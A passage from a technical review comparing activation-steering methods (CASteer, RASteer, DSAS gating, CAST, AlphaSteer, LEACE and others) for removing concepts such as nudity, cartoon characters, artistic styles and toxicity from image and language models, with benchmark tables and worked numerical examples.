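The best of the other methods that Gaintseva and colleagues compare on Stable Diffusion 1.4 leaves 18 detected body parts. More than half of the original 646 detections were bellies, armpits and feet, but the fall is just as steep for female breasts, from 183 to 4. Wu and colleagues also ran CASteer and got a drop from 612 to 24, so the result holds up outside the original group. A low count does not show what replaced the nudity, because an image of a clothed person and an image of an empty beach both count as zero.

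The averaged vector for all seven categories removes much less. A quarter of the pictures remain inappropriate, compared with 27.0 percent for Receler. It cuts sexual content from 60.2 to 20.7 percent, but hate only from 44.2 to 29.0 percent. Averaging seven directions weakens each of them, and hate may also have no typical look for a single direction to capture.

Steering again removes Snoopy well, but one competitor does nearly as well with far less damage. The table shows CLIP scores for Snoopy and Mickey, and FID between steered and unsteered pictures for three of the five other concepts, all in Stable Diffusion 1.4. DoCo is a fine-tuning method, and SAFREE edits the text vectors.

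| Method | Snoopy score | Mickey score | Mickey FID | Dogs FID | Legislators FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 74.7 | – | – | – |
| CASteer, unclipped | 45.8 | 70.4 | 93.0 | 31.8 | 40.9 |
| CASteer, clipped | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 31.8 | 37.1 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| SAFREE | 54.7 | 68.1 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 55.4 |
| Receler, aggressive setting | 45.7 | 55.6 | 143.5 | 68.9 | 42.7 |

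CASteer barely changes the scores for the other four concepts. SpongeBob's score drops from 74.1 to 72.4, Pikachu's stays within a point of its original value, and those for dogs and legislators don't fall. The pictures still match their prompts. But judged on this test alone, DoCo is the better method, because its Snoopy score is within a point of clipped CASteer's and its pictures of legislators change much less.

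CASteer's advantage appears when the prompt doesn't name the concept, because it works on cross-attention outputs and doesn't depend on a particular word. Gaintseva and colleagues removed Mickey and then used prompts such as "A mouse from Disneyland". SPM and DoCo often still drew Mickey. People judged that CASteer had removed more of Mickey than SPM in 156 of 185 cases, and that SPM had removed more in 4. On the I2P prompts, which often invoke nudity indirectly, DoCo raised the nudity count from 646 to 906.

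People also rated the pictures from the Snoopy test and found Snoopy in 3.3 percent of CASteer's, 44.4 percent of SPM's and none of Receler's. They then ranked the three methods by how much of Mickey remained, with 1 the best. SPM averaged 1.05, CASteer 2.22 and Receler 2.73.

Removing a second concept adds to the damage. To remove Snoopy and nudity together, Gaintseva and colleagues made the two vectors perpendicular and applied them one after the other. This removed both concepts almost as completely as before, with a Snoopy score of 50.3 and 14 exposed body parts. FID for legislators rose from 40.9 to 99.9, though they call the performance comparable to removing one concept.

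### Better pictures or different pictures?

Removing nudity with clipping lowered FID against photographs from 14.04 to 13.02 for pictures generated from COCO captions. The CLIP score, which measures how well each picture matches its caption, fell slightly, from 31.34 to 31.09. The lower FID suggests an improvement, but neither score measures how much individual pictures changed.

The results for artistic style give a different impression because they compare each picture with its unsteered version. The table compares CASteer with other methods on the earlier Van Gogh test in Stable Diffusion 1.4. GPT-4o again judges whether the pictures show the requested artist's style. UCE and RECE edit the model's cross-attention weights.

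| Method | Van Gogh recognised | Change in Van Gogh pictures (LPIPS) | Change in other artists' pictures (LPIPS) | Other artists recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | – | – | 95% |
| UCE | 95% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 98% |
| RECE | 80% | 0.31 | 0.08 | 93% |
| SAFREE | 35% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 85% |
| CASteer, clipped | 25% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 86% |

CASteer changed the other artists' pictures by 0.30, six times as much as UCE did. UCE changed them less because it removed very little of Van Gogh's style, and GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh as often as before. No method in the table removes the style thoroughly and leaves the other pictures alone. Still, CASteer changed the other artists' pictures about two-thirds as much as the Van Gogh pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it acts only where the concept is present. The change to the other artists' pictures was smaller in the larger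 models, at 0.19 in SDXL and 0.14 in SANA.

The FID and LPIPS results are compatible, since a changed picture can be just as good as the original. The FID result comes from removing nudity and the LPIPS result from removing a style, but Wu and colleagues measured LPIPS for nudity removal too, using COCO captions. CASteer's pictures differed from the unsteered ones by 0.351, while the CLIP score fell only from 30.96 to 30.88. UCE was worst on this test at 0.618, even though it changed pictures little when removing styles.

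CASteer therefore preserves unrelated content in the sense that the pictures keep their quality and their subject, but it still changes pictures that don't contain the concept.

### Does the dot product measure only the concept?

If it did, pictures of Mickey would score zero on the Snoopy vector and come out unchanged. But they do change, probably because Snoopy and Mickey share a "cartoon character" direction.

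Suppose the first coordinate represents what is unique to Snoopy and the second what all cartoon characters share. The contrast pairs add Snoopy to pictures of birds and turtles, so the difference contains both, and the steering vector might be (0.8, 0.6). A Mickey patch at (0, 5) contains nothing unique to Snoopy, but it scores 0.6 × 5 = 3. At β = 1 the rule subtracts 3 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (−2.4, 3.2). The patch loses over a third of its cartoon-character component, and its Snoopy component becomes negative. Clipping doesn't help, because the score is positive. A patch from a picture of a legislator, with zero in both coordinates, would not change.

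Wu and colleagues checked this directly with a vector for removing Sonic the Hedgehog. They counted the rule as active when an activation's score passed the default threshold. It was active for 65 percent of the activations from pictures of Snoopy, which it should have left unchanged, and inactive for 21 percent of those from pictures of Sonic. In one example, removing Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. The two percentages probably overstate the errors somewhat, because a barely positive score causes only a tiny change and some of the missed activations may come from the background. But they are consistent with an earlier result, in which clipping a constant Snoopy shift did almost nothing to protect Mickey.

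The damage also grows with similarity, as the shared-direction account predicts. *MidSteer* reports the results of using the unclipped rule to remove chihuahuas from SDXL. The last five columns show FID between steered and unsteered pictures.

| Strength β | Chihuahua score | Dogs | Cats | Wolves | Muffins | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 35.2 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
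| 1.5 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 48.9 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 155.5 | 69.0 | 44.1 | 27.3 | 31.9 |

Images of dogs were affected most. At β = 2 their CLIP score fell from 66.3 to 54.1, and many no longer showed a recognisable dog. Removing horses similarly changed cows (79.8) far more than motorcycles (17.4). People who want to block one breed or one cartoon character need to remove it without affecting related concepts, which may be hard when one concept includes the other, as dogs include chihuahuas.

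The table also casts doubt on β = 2 as a default. Increasing β from 1.5 to 2 lowered the chihuahua score by less than a point but raised FID for dogs by more than half.

Even muffins and legislators changed somewhat. The rule assumes that a score of zero means the concept is absent, but CASteer's way of building vectors doesn't guarantee this. If ordinary pictures average a score of 1, the rule at β = 2 moves them to −1, whether or not they show the concept. *MidSteer* proves that the rule at β = 1 is the smallest change that removes every linear trace of a concept, but the proof requires that activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions.

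In language models, the same rule was barely selective. *MidSteer* applied it to every self-attention layer of Llama 2 7B to remove horses and had another language model score the replies from 0 to 10 for how much of each subject they contained. At β = 2, the horse score fell only from 8.6 to 8.4. At β = 3, it fell to 1.5, but the motorcycle score also fell from 8.5 to 3.4 and the legislator score from 8.4 to 2.6. Above β = 2, the rule no longer preserves the activation's length. At β = 3, it turns a component of 1 into −2, and repeating this in every layer may have broken the model. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same general collapse.

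### Taking out the shared part

If the trouble is the shared part of the direction, one can try removing that part from the steering vector. Wu and colleagues do this in RASteer. They compute a steering vector for each concept they want to keep, find the part of s that lies in the space these vectors span, and subtract a fraction λ of it:

d = (s − λs_shared) / ‖s − λs_shared‖

They then use d in place of s in the clipped rule. In the example, let the vector for Mickey be (0, 1). The shared part of (0.8, 0.6) is (0, 0.6). With λ = 1, d is (1, 0), so the Mickey patch at (0, 5) scores zero and stays unchanged. With β = 1, a Snoopy patch at (4, 5) becomes (0, 5), which still represents a cartoon character but no longer Snoopy.

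Wu and colleagues worry that removing all of the shared part could leave too little of the target, so they set λ = 1 − ‖s_shared‖² separately for each layer and step. In this example, λ is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and d becomes about (0.97, 0.26). The Mickey patch moves to (−1.3, 4.7), which is still clearly better than (−2.4, 3.2).

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, RASteer removed Snoopy more fully than CASteer and did less damage to other characters. FID for Mickey was 82 with RASteer and 180 with CASteer, for SpongeBob 84 and 135, and for Pikachu 46 and 66. A CLIP-based classifier still recognised Snoopy in 10.8 percent of the pictures with RASteer and at least 35 percent with CASteer. The FIDs for CASteer are higher than in its own paper, perhaps because Wu and colleagues used fewer pictures. The results are good evidence that the shared part causes much of the damage, since the two methods differ mainly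 in the direction they use.

The case for the adjustable λ is weaker. With λ fixed at 1, the classifier recognised Snoopy in 12.1 percent of the pictures, practically the same as with the adjustable λ, and Van Gogh in 11.2 percent instead of 32.9. The other concepts changed less. Only the CLIP score and FID of the target pictures favoured the adjustable version.

It is also unclear how far the protection extends beyond the concepts chosen for it. Wu and colleagues tested it on Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu, the same concepts they had chosen to protect. For nudity they protected people, dogs, cars, pizza, trains and benches, and LPIPS on COCO captions fell only from 0.351 to 0.304. These six things are common in everyday photographs, so even this was a weak test on subjects outside the protected set.

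AdaVD, a related method introduced in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), leaves other pictures almost unchanged. It also subtracts a projection, but from the value vectors of the prompt's tokens before they reach the image patches. It multiplies the projection by a factor that stays near zero unless the token's value vector points in much the same direction as the target's. CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026), adds a correction for shared structure by shrinking, rather than removing, the parts of the direction along which a set of protected concepts is strong.

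| Pictures of | CASteer | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | 93.0 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| SpongeBob | 81.4 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Pikachu | 38.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Dogs | 31.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Legislators | 40.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

These are FIDs after removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CASteer column comes from a different paper with different sampling settings, but that cannot explain a gap this large. SPM's FID for Mickey is 22.1 in the CASteer paper and 33.1 in the CARE paper, so the CARE paper's test is not the easier one. Weak removal doesn't explain the low FIDs of AdaVD and CARE either, since their Snoopy scores are 50.7 and 48.6 when converted to CASteer's scale.

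The correction for shared structure accounts for little of this, since AdaVD does nearly as well as CARE without it. The difference more likely comes from the gate and from working on the prompt's tokens. A prompt for Mickey contains no token that closely resembles "Snoopy", so the gate stays shut and the picture stays the same. But every prompt in this test names its subject, so the results don't show how AdaVD or CARE would handle "a mouse from Disneyland", where CASteer did well because it detects the concept in the picture rather than in the words.

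## Can a classifier decide when to steer?

CASteer uses the same vector to detect a concept and to remove it. That works only when the concept that should trigger steering is also the one to change. For example, a filter that blurs pictures of bananas has to detect bananas but add blur. The dot product with a blur vector measures blur, so neither CASteer's rule nor its clipped version could be used to pick out the pictures of bananas.

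Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, takes its shift from an existing method such as CAA. A small classifier at each layer, called the gate, sets how much of that shift each activation receives.

### How the gate works

Let a be an activation and T(a) the same activation after full steering. The gate's output h, a number between 0 and 1, blends the two:

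a′ = (1 − h)a + hT(a)

With CAA, T(a) is a + αv, so the formula becomes a′ = a + hαv. If the full shift is 3, an activation with h = 0.9 moves by 2.7 and one with h = 0.05 moves by 0.15.

The gate is a logistic classifier:

h = σ(θ · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the vector θ and the number b. A score of 0 inside the brackets gives h = 0.5, a score of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and a score of −2.9 gives about 0.05.

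Independent evidence supports using separate directions to detect and to steer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They let each direction change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for steering. Steering worked better with directions close to the difference of means, the direction that CAA uses. This held for 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

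Suppose two groups of activations differ by (3, 1) on average, with a within-group variance of 9 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The best linear detector divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.33, 4), so it relies mostly on the second coordinate. Its separability d′ is 2.2, compared with 1.1 for the difference of means. But shifting activations along (0.33, 4) would barely change the first coordinate, where the groups differ most.

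### Source, target and control sets

DSAS needs three sets of examples. The source set contains inputs that need steering, the target set shows the desired result, and the control set contains inputs that steering should leave alone. CAA makes its vector from the source and target sets, and the gate learns to separate the source set from the control set.

In the blurring experiment, the banana prompts are the source set and their blurred versions are the target set. The control set has 32 prompts about other things, such as a chessboard or a lighthouse. For reducing toxicity in language models, the researchers used 32 toxic sentences as the source set and 32 non-toxic sentences each for the target and control sets. One non-toxic set could serve as both, because steering should move toxic text toward ordinary non-toxic text and preserve text that is already non-toxic.

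Steering away from a narrow topic requires a separate control set for the classifier. In another test, the researchers steered a language model away from bananas, using 32 refusals as the target. A classifier trained only to separate banana sentences from refusals would not have learned how to treat a question about cats. The researchers therefore used control sentences with the same form as the banana sentences but a different subject, such as one giving the scientific name of the cat instead of the banana plant. As with contrast pairs, this stops the classifier from relying on sentence structure.

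The gate can confine a shift to the right inputs, but it doesn't improve the shift itself. For the opening "Once upon a time", plain CAA drifted into a programming question, while the gated version, even at twice the strength, continued a story about an old man. For a prompt about a monkey's favourite food, plain CAA still wrote about bananas. The gated version avoided them but produced nonsense about numbers and text files instead of a refusal.

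### Why training uses averages

The labels apply to whole sentences or pictures. Most words in a toxic sentence may be harmless, and the labels don't mark which ones are toxic. The researchers therefore train each gate on activations averaged over each sentence or picture. When the model runs, the gate scores every token or patch separately.

This can work because the score inside σ is linear, so the score of a sentence's average activation is the average of its tokens' scores. If two tokens score 4 and −2, their average activation scores 1. The gate value h is then 0.73 for the average, but 0.98 for the first token and 0.12 for the second.

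The gate picks out toxic words better than chance, but far from reliably. The test used 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic comments, a toxic token received a higher gate value than a harmless one 70 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Individual tokens also lie further apart than sentence averages, so a vector made from averages may be too short. In Gemma 2 2B, the distance between the means of clearly toxic and clearly non-toxic tokens was 2.84 times the distance between the source and target averages. The gate selected these tokens, and leaving out the intermediate ones exaggerates the ratio. Still, the larger distance between tokens helps explain why gated steering often works best at strengths above 1. At strength 2, the shifts in the earlier example become 5.4 and 0.3.

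With only 64 examples and over a thousand numbers per activation, a classifier could separate the training set by chance, a problem Braun's classifiers also had. The researchers therefore use principal component analysis to reduce each average to its coordinates along the five directions in which the examples vary most. One direction was too few, and more than five gave similar accuracy. Overfitting turned out not to be serious even without this reduction, so the clearest benefit was that training ran 40 to 57 times faster. The reduction could also discard the difference between source and control inputs, if that difference lies outside the five directions.

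After training, the researchers combine the reduction with the classifier, so each gate needs only one dot product per activation. Two Qwen models generated text 2 to 6 percent more slowly with gated CAA than with plain CAA.

### Blurring only the bananas

Plain CAA blurred pictures of the six stand-in concepts about as much as unrelated pictures. With the gate, the blur score rose much more for pictures of the target concept, and unrelated pictures stayed closer to their originals as the strength increased. In the published examples, bananas become heavily blurred while most other subjects hardly change.

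Within a picture, however, the blur usually spreads beyond the object. In one banana picture, the gate values peak over the banana but are also clearly raised elsewhere. Training on whole-picture averages is one likely reason, and the control prompts may be another. Many banana prompts mention tables, kitchens or other food, while most control prompts describe quite different scenes, so the gate may have learned to respond to the setting as well as the fruit. Attention layers also mix information between patches, so a patch of tablecloth may carry some information about the banana beside it.

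The experiment is good evidence that a gate can distinguish very different pictures, but the test is small and easy, and it uses harmless stand-in concepts. None of the unrelated test prompts includes another fruit, so the results don't show whether the banana gate would open for a lemon. A comparison between similar concepts exposed CASteer's difficulty with Snoopy and Mickey Mouse. Several unrelated test prompts also closely resemble the control prompts, since both sets include a sports car, a city skyline at night and a hot drink next to something to read.

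Every target prompt names its concept, so a program that searched the prompt for the word "banana" would have made no mistakes. The researchers didn't test prompts that only hint at the concept, for which a gate on activations would be more useful. They also used a one-step model, so the results don't show how errors in the gate might build up over many denoising steps.

### Three other ways to decide

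Researchers had already proposed several methods for steering language models selectively.

- CAST, from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, adds the full steering vector if an activation's alignment with a separate condition vector crosses a threshold.
- MERA, from Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, predicts the model's error from an activation and, if the prediction is above a threshold, makes the smallest shift that lowers it to the threshold.
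- AlphaSteer, from Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, multiplies each activation by a learned matrix that gives almost zero for harmless prompts and a refusal vector for malicious ones, and adds the result.

CAST's switch is either on or off, and once it is on, steering continues for the rest of the reply. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, the original implementation checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt. It would therefore miss a reply that becomes toxic halfway through.

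MERA's formula is close to CASteer's clipped rule. If the predictor is a vector w of length 1 and the threshold is 0, MERA subtracts (w · a)w whenever w · a is positive, just as the clipped rule does at β = 1. MERA also calibrates the threshold on separate examples. If no threshold improves accuracy by more than a statistical margin, MERA doesn't steer at all. The margin is

√(log(2K/δ) / (2N))

where K is the number of thresholds tried, N is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of error. With ten thresholds, 500 examples and a risk of 1 percent, accuracy would have to rise by 8.7 percentage points. The guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so it says nothing about unrelated ones.

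To see how AlphaSteer works, suppose harmless activations vary only in the first coordinate, like (2, 0) and (5, 0), and a malicious one is at (3, 2). A matrix whose output depends only on the second coordinate can map (3, 2) to the refusal vector r and both harmless activations to zero. Because the mapping is linear, an activation at (4, 1) then receives r/2, and one at (3, −2) receives −r, which pushes the model away from refusing. Real harmless activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so AlphaSteer treats the directions with the least variation, typically 60 percent of all directions, as if they had none.

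### Toxicity at a fixed cost

Stronger steering usually removes more toxicity but does more damage, so a fair comparison has to fix one of the two. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues let each method raise perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5 percent and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3 percent, both relative to the unsteered model. They report the least toxic setting within these limits. The table shows the percentage of toxicity, as scored by a classifier, in replies to prompts designed to provoke it.

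| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with gate | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| Inference-time intervention with gate | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with gate | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
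| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |

The gate lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons. With CAA, toxicity fell from 13.67 to 8.64 percent in the smaller Qwen model and from 14.19 to 9.79 percent in the larger one. The gate reduces the damage to ordinary text, so toxic text can be steered more strongly. The control set contained no encyclopedia articles or exam questions, so the gate seems to have generalised beyond its training examples.

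The comparison with the other selective methods is less one-sided. In the larger Qwen model, CAST reduced toxicity more than the gated versions of LinEAS and inference-time intervention, and only gated CAA did better. In Gemma, CAST's condition rarely triggered, so it removed little toxicity. AlphaSteer was at a disadvantage because its matrix has millions of parameters, and the researchers apparently fitted it to the same few dozen examples as the gate. Its inventors used about 14,000 harmless and 2,000 malicious prompts. The table therefore shows only which methods work with very little data.

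### Training the gate and the shift together

The researchers also trained the gate jointly with LinEAS, which already optimises its maps for all layers at once. The loss has two parts:

loss = distance(steered source, target) + γ × (change in control activations)

The first part of the loss makes steering effective, and the second penalises side effects on the control set. Without the penalty, the gates open almost fully for every input because nothing else in the loss discourages it.

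The results are mixed. In Gemma, toxicity fell to between 0.91 and 1.64 percent, depending on the gate function, compared with 2.26 percent for separately trained gates. In the smaller Qwen model, the best result was 5.18 percent, which was worse than with separate gates. In the larger Qwen model, toxicity was about the same with either method. The penalty also needs tuning. In a version tested on the smaller Qwen model, raising γ from 1 to 50 increased toxicity from 12.38 to 23.07 percent, close to the 25.50 percent measured without steering.

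### When the classifier is wrong

A classifier that has learned nothing useful gives h ≈ 0.5 for every input. The full shift of 3 then becomes 1.5 for toxic and harmless inputs alike, which is plain CAA at half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to the training activations. They consider this a safe fallback because it is no worse than the original method. But the gate was meant to protect unrelated images from plain CAA, and this fallback does not protect them.

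One can instead switch off steering at layers where the classifier performs poorly, but the system then fails in the opposite way, by letting unwanted content through. In the blurring experiment, the researchers skipped every layer where the classifier's cross-validated accuracy was below 75 percent. They also tried multiplying h by 2A − 1, where A is the accuracy, so that a layer at 50 percent gets no steering and one at 75 percent gets half. This produced the same trade-off without a threshold to tune.

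For toxicity, the gates correctly classified 76 to 80 percent of 600 new comments. Their outputs were well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the comments with h near 0.8 were toxic. But h measures uncertainty, not how much steering an input needs. A comment with h = 0.5 gets half the full shift, which is too little if the comment is toxic and too much if it is harmless. Selective steering also requires more than ranking inputs correctly, which the researchers argue is all the gate has to do. A gate that gave 0.6 to every toxic input and 0.5 to every harmless one would rank them perfectly but steer them almost equally.

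A classifier does more harm when it is confidently wrong, which can happen if its control set is unrepresentative. Tests by Sheng and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B show how severe the harm can be. They measured how often the model refused jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past its safety training), how often it answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and its accuracy on 100 math problems from GSM8K.

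| Method | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless questions answered | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector for every prompt | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

CAST handled the harmless questions well but failed every math problem, as it did in two other models. Sheng and colleagues think its condition misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. In CAST's original tests, the steered models refused only 2 to 6 percent of harmless prompts, but those prompts came from the same general collection as the harmless training examples. AlphaSteer's control set included 900 math problems, which probably helps explain its high score. A developer therefore has to anticipate which kinds of harmless input the model will receive. For an image generator, the harmless examples would need to include close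 neighbours of the target, such as Mickey when removing Snoopy.

The gate also relies on a flat boundary to separate source from control activations. Suppose the source examples lie at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and the control examples at (0, 0). No straight line has both source groups on one side and the controls on the other, so the classifier's output would settle near 0.5. A more flexible classifier could separate them but would need more examples.

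A good gate can't fix a harmful shift, either. Adding CAA vectors to the MLP outputs of Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised perplexity above 100 and cut MMLU accuracy to below 25 percent, with or without the gate.

Sadeghi and Becker tested gated steering on a different task, making a model say "I don't know" when it would otherwise answer a factual question wrongly. They steered the model only on questions that a probe had flagged. They decided in advance that the gate should keep at least 80 percent of the abstentions that steering added on questions where the model was wrong and uncertain, and remove at least half of those it added on questions the model answered correctly. The gate protected correct answers, but only one of the three models, Qwen, met both conditions.

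## How can one concept replace another with the least disturbance?

Concept switching specifies what the model draws in place of a removed concept, for example a motorcycle wherever the prompt asks for a horse, while removal alone leaves this open. A good switch leaves everything else unchanged, including the motorcycles that users ask for. *MidSteer*, which shares authors with CASteer, derives a formula for this. It starts from least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a concept-removal method that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023).

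### Removing every linear trace

LEACE aims to prevent any linear classifier from detecting the concept. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when activations with the concept and activations without it have the same average. Any linear classifier then gives both groups the same average score and, under the usual convex losses, does no better than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer.

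Equivalently, every number in the activation must have zero covariance with the concept's label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Before any editing, these covariances form a vector

u = p(1 − p) × (average with the concept − average without it)

where p is the share of examples that contain the concept. So u points in the same direction as a CAA vector made from these examples.

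Many maps would bring u to zero, including one that turns every activation into the same vector. LEACE considers only affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant vector. Among those that remove u, it chooses the one that moves activations least, measured by the average squared distance. If x is an activation minus the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the solution is

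x′ = x − u (uᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

The fraction is a single number that estimates how much of the concept the activation contains, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of u.

CASteer's projection rule at β = 1 is the special case where activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions, so Σ cancels out and leaves x − ⟨s, x⟩s, where s is u scaled to length 1. With real activations, projection still removes every linear trace at that layer, but it usually moves activations further than necessary. The two methods subtract along the same direction and differ only in how much they subtract.

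### Correlated features

The difference matters when features are correlated, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation responds to both horses and grass, and the second responds only to grass. If the amounts of horse and grass vary independently, each with a variance of 1, then Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Suppose half the pictures contain horses, and their activations average 1.6 higher than those of the other pictures on the first coordinate and the same on the second. Then u is 0.25 × (1.6, 0) = (0.4, 0).

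Projection removes the whole first coordinate. LEACE removes the first coordinate minus the second, because uᵀΣ⁻¹ is (0.4, −0.4). The table shows the results relative to the average.

| Horse | Grass | Activation | After projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

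In the first row, projection removes 1 even though the picture has no more horse than average. LEACE calculates 1 − 1 = 0 and changes nothing, because the grass accounts for the first coordinate. The average squared movement over all pictures is 2 for projection and 1 for LEACE, but LEACE doesn't move every activation less. In the last row, it moves an activation that projection leaves unchanged.

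LEACE thus uses one direction, Σ⁻¹u, to detect the concept and another, u, to change the activation. The gate in DSAS also separates detection from steering, but it needs a trained classifier. The correction by Xenos and colleagues for confounded data also uses covariances, but it changes the direction of the steering vector, not the amount of steering.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, describe the cost of ignoring correlations in a more general way. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along all features other than the target:

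damage = average over other features f of (f · shift)²

If two of three other features point along (1, 0) and one along (0, 1), a shift of (1, 0) disturbs them by 2/3 and a shift of (0, 1) by 1/3. Plain vector addition treats both shifts as equally disruptive. In Qwen2.5-14B, an estimate of this disturbance had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. Stronger steering would increase the disturbance and lower accuracy anyway, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the measure captures the cause of the lower accuracy.

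Minimising this kind of damage would normally require knowing which features matter. LEACE doesn't require this knowledge, because the same map minimises the average squared distance that representations move, however one weights the directions, as Belrose and colleagues prove.

### Does moving activations less do less damage?

Belrose and colleagues tested this by removing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from seven language models. They edited the input to every block in order, so that each map took the earlier edits into account. They compared LEACE with SAL, a projection method that also removes every linear trace but doesn't adjust for correlations. In LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing equally many random directions left the error at 0.69. LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models. SAL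 also lacks LEACE's constant term, so the adjustment for correlations may not explain the whole difference.

In *MidSteer*'s image experiments, LEACE at β = 1.5 lowered SDXL's CLIP score for chihuahuas to 48.5, the same score as with CASteer's unclipped rule, so the two can be compared at equal strength of removal. The table shows LEACE's FIDs for other subjects beside those given earlier for CASteer's rule.

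| Pictures of | CASteer's rule | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 99.9 | 47.6 |
| Cats | 48.9 | 27.1 |
| Wolves | 34.0 | 21.3 |
| Muffins | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Legislators | 27.8 | 27.0 |

LEACE roughly halved the change to dogs and cats but made almost no difference for muffins and legislators. One would expect this if the damage to related animals comes from features they share with chihuahuas. LEACE also reduced the change to Mickey Mouse, the character most affected by removing Snoopy. At β = 1.5, FID for Mickey was 42.3 with LEACE and 71.8 with CASteer's rule, although LEACE left slightly more of Snoopy (51.2 against 49.9). Pictures of legislators changed a little more with LEACE (FID 32.5 against 27.5).

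### What "optimal" guarantees

LEACE removes only linear traces, but the later layers of a network are nonlinear. In the earlier example where the DSAS gate failed, the source activations lay on both sides of the control activations. The two groups have equal averages, so LEACE would change nothing, but a later layer could easily separate them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative when used to rank examples. For example, the scores 0, 0 and 3 have the same average as 1, 1 and 1, but the second group has the higher score in six of the nine pairwise comparisons.

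Removing the linear traces of a concept can have little effect on a model's replies. In a test on Llama 2 7B, LEACE at β = 1 should have removed every linear trace of horses from the outputs of the self-attention layers, yet the judge's score for how much the replies were about horses fell only from 8.6 to 8.5 out of 10. One likely reason is that the word "horse" also reaches later layers through the residual stream, which this method doesn't edit directly. At β = 3 the horse score fell to 0.2, but the scores for motorcycles and legislators also fell, from about 8.5 to 4.6. The same strength worked much better in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the horse score fell to 0.6 and the scores for all the other subjects stayed above 8.

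The map is proven to minimise the average squared movement of activations at one layer, over the examples used to estimate Σ, but not the visible change in the pictures. It would minimise both, at least for small shifts, if every picture responded to a shift in its activations in the same way, because the minimum holds for every weighting of the directions. But pictures respond differently, and SDXL applies a separate map at each of its 70 cross-attention layers in every denoising step. The proof doesn't cover how these changes combine.

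### Why reflection swaps both ways

To replace horses with motorcycles, CASteer subtracts the average activation for motorcycles from the average for horses to get a steering vector. It then applies its rule at β = 2, which reflects each activation by reversing its component along that vector.

Suppose the activations are standardised, with horses at (2, 0) and motorcycles at (0, 2) on average. The vector points along (1, −1), and reflecting an activation exchanges its two coordinates. The average horse moves to (0, 2) as intended, but the average motorcycle moves to (2, 0). Any reflection that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses, because reflecting twice returns an activation to where it started.

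LEACE-Switch, which *MidSteer* introduces first, adjusts the reflection for correlations by subtracting twice as much as LEACE:

x′ = x − 2u (uᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

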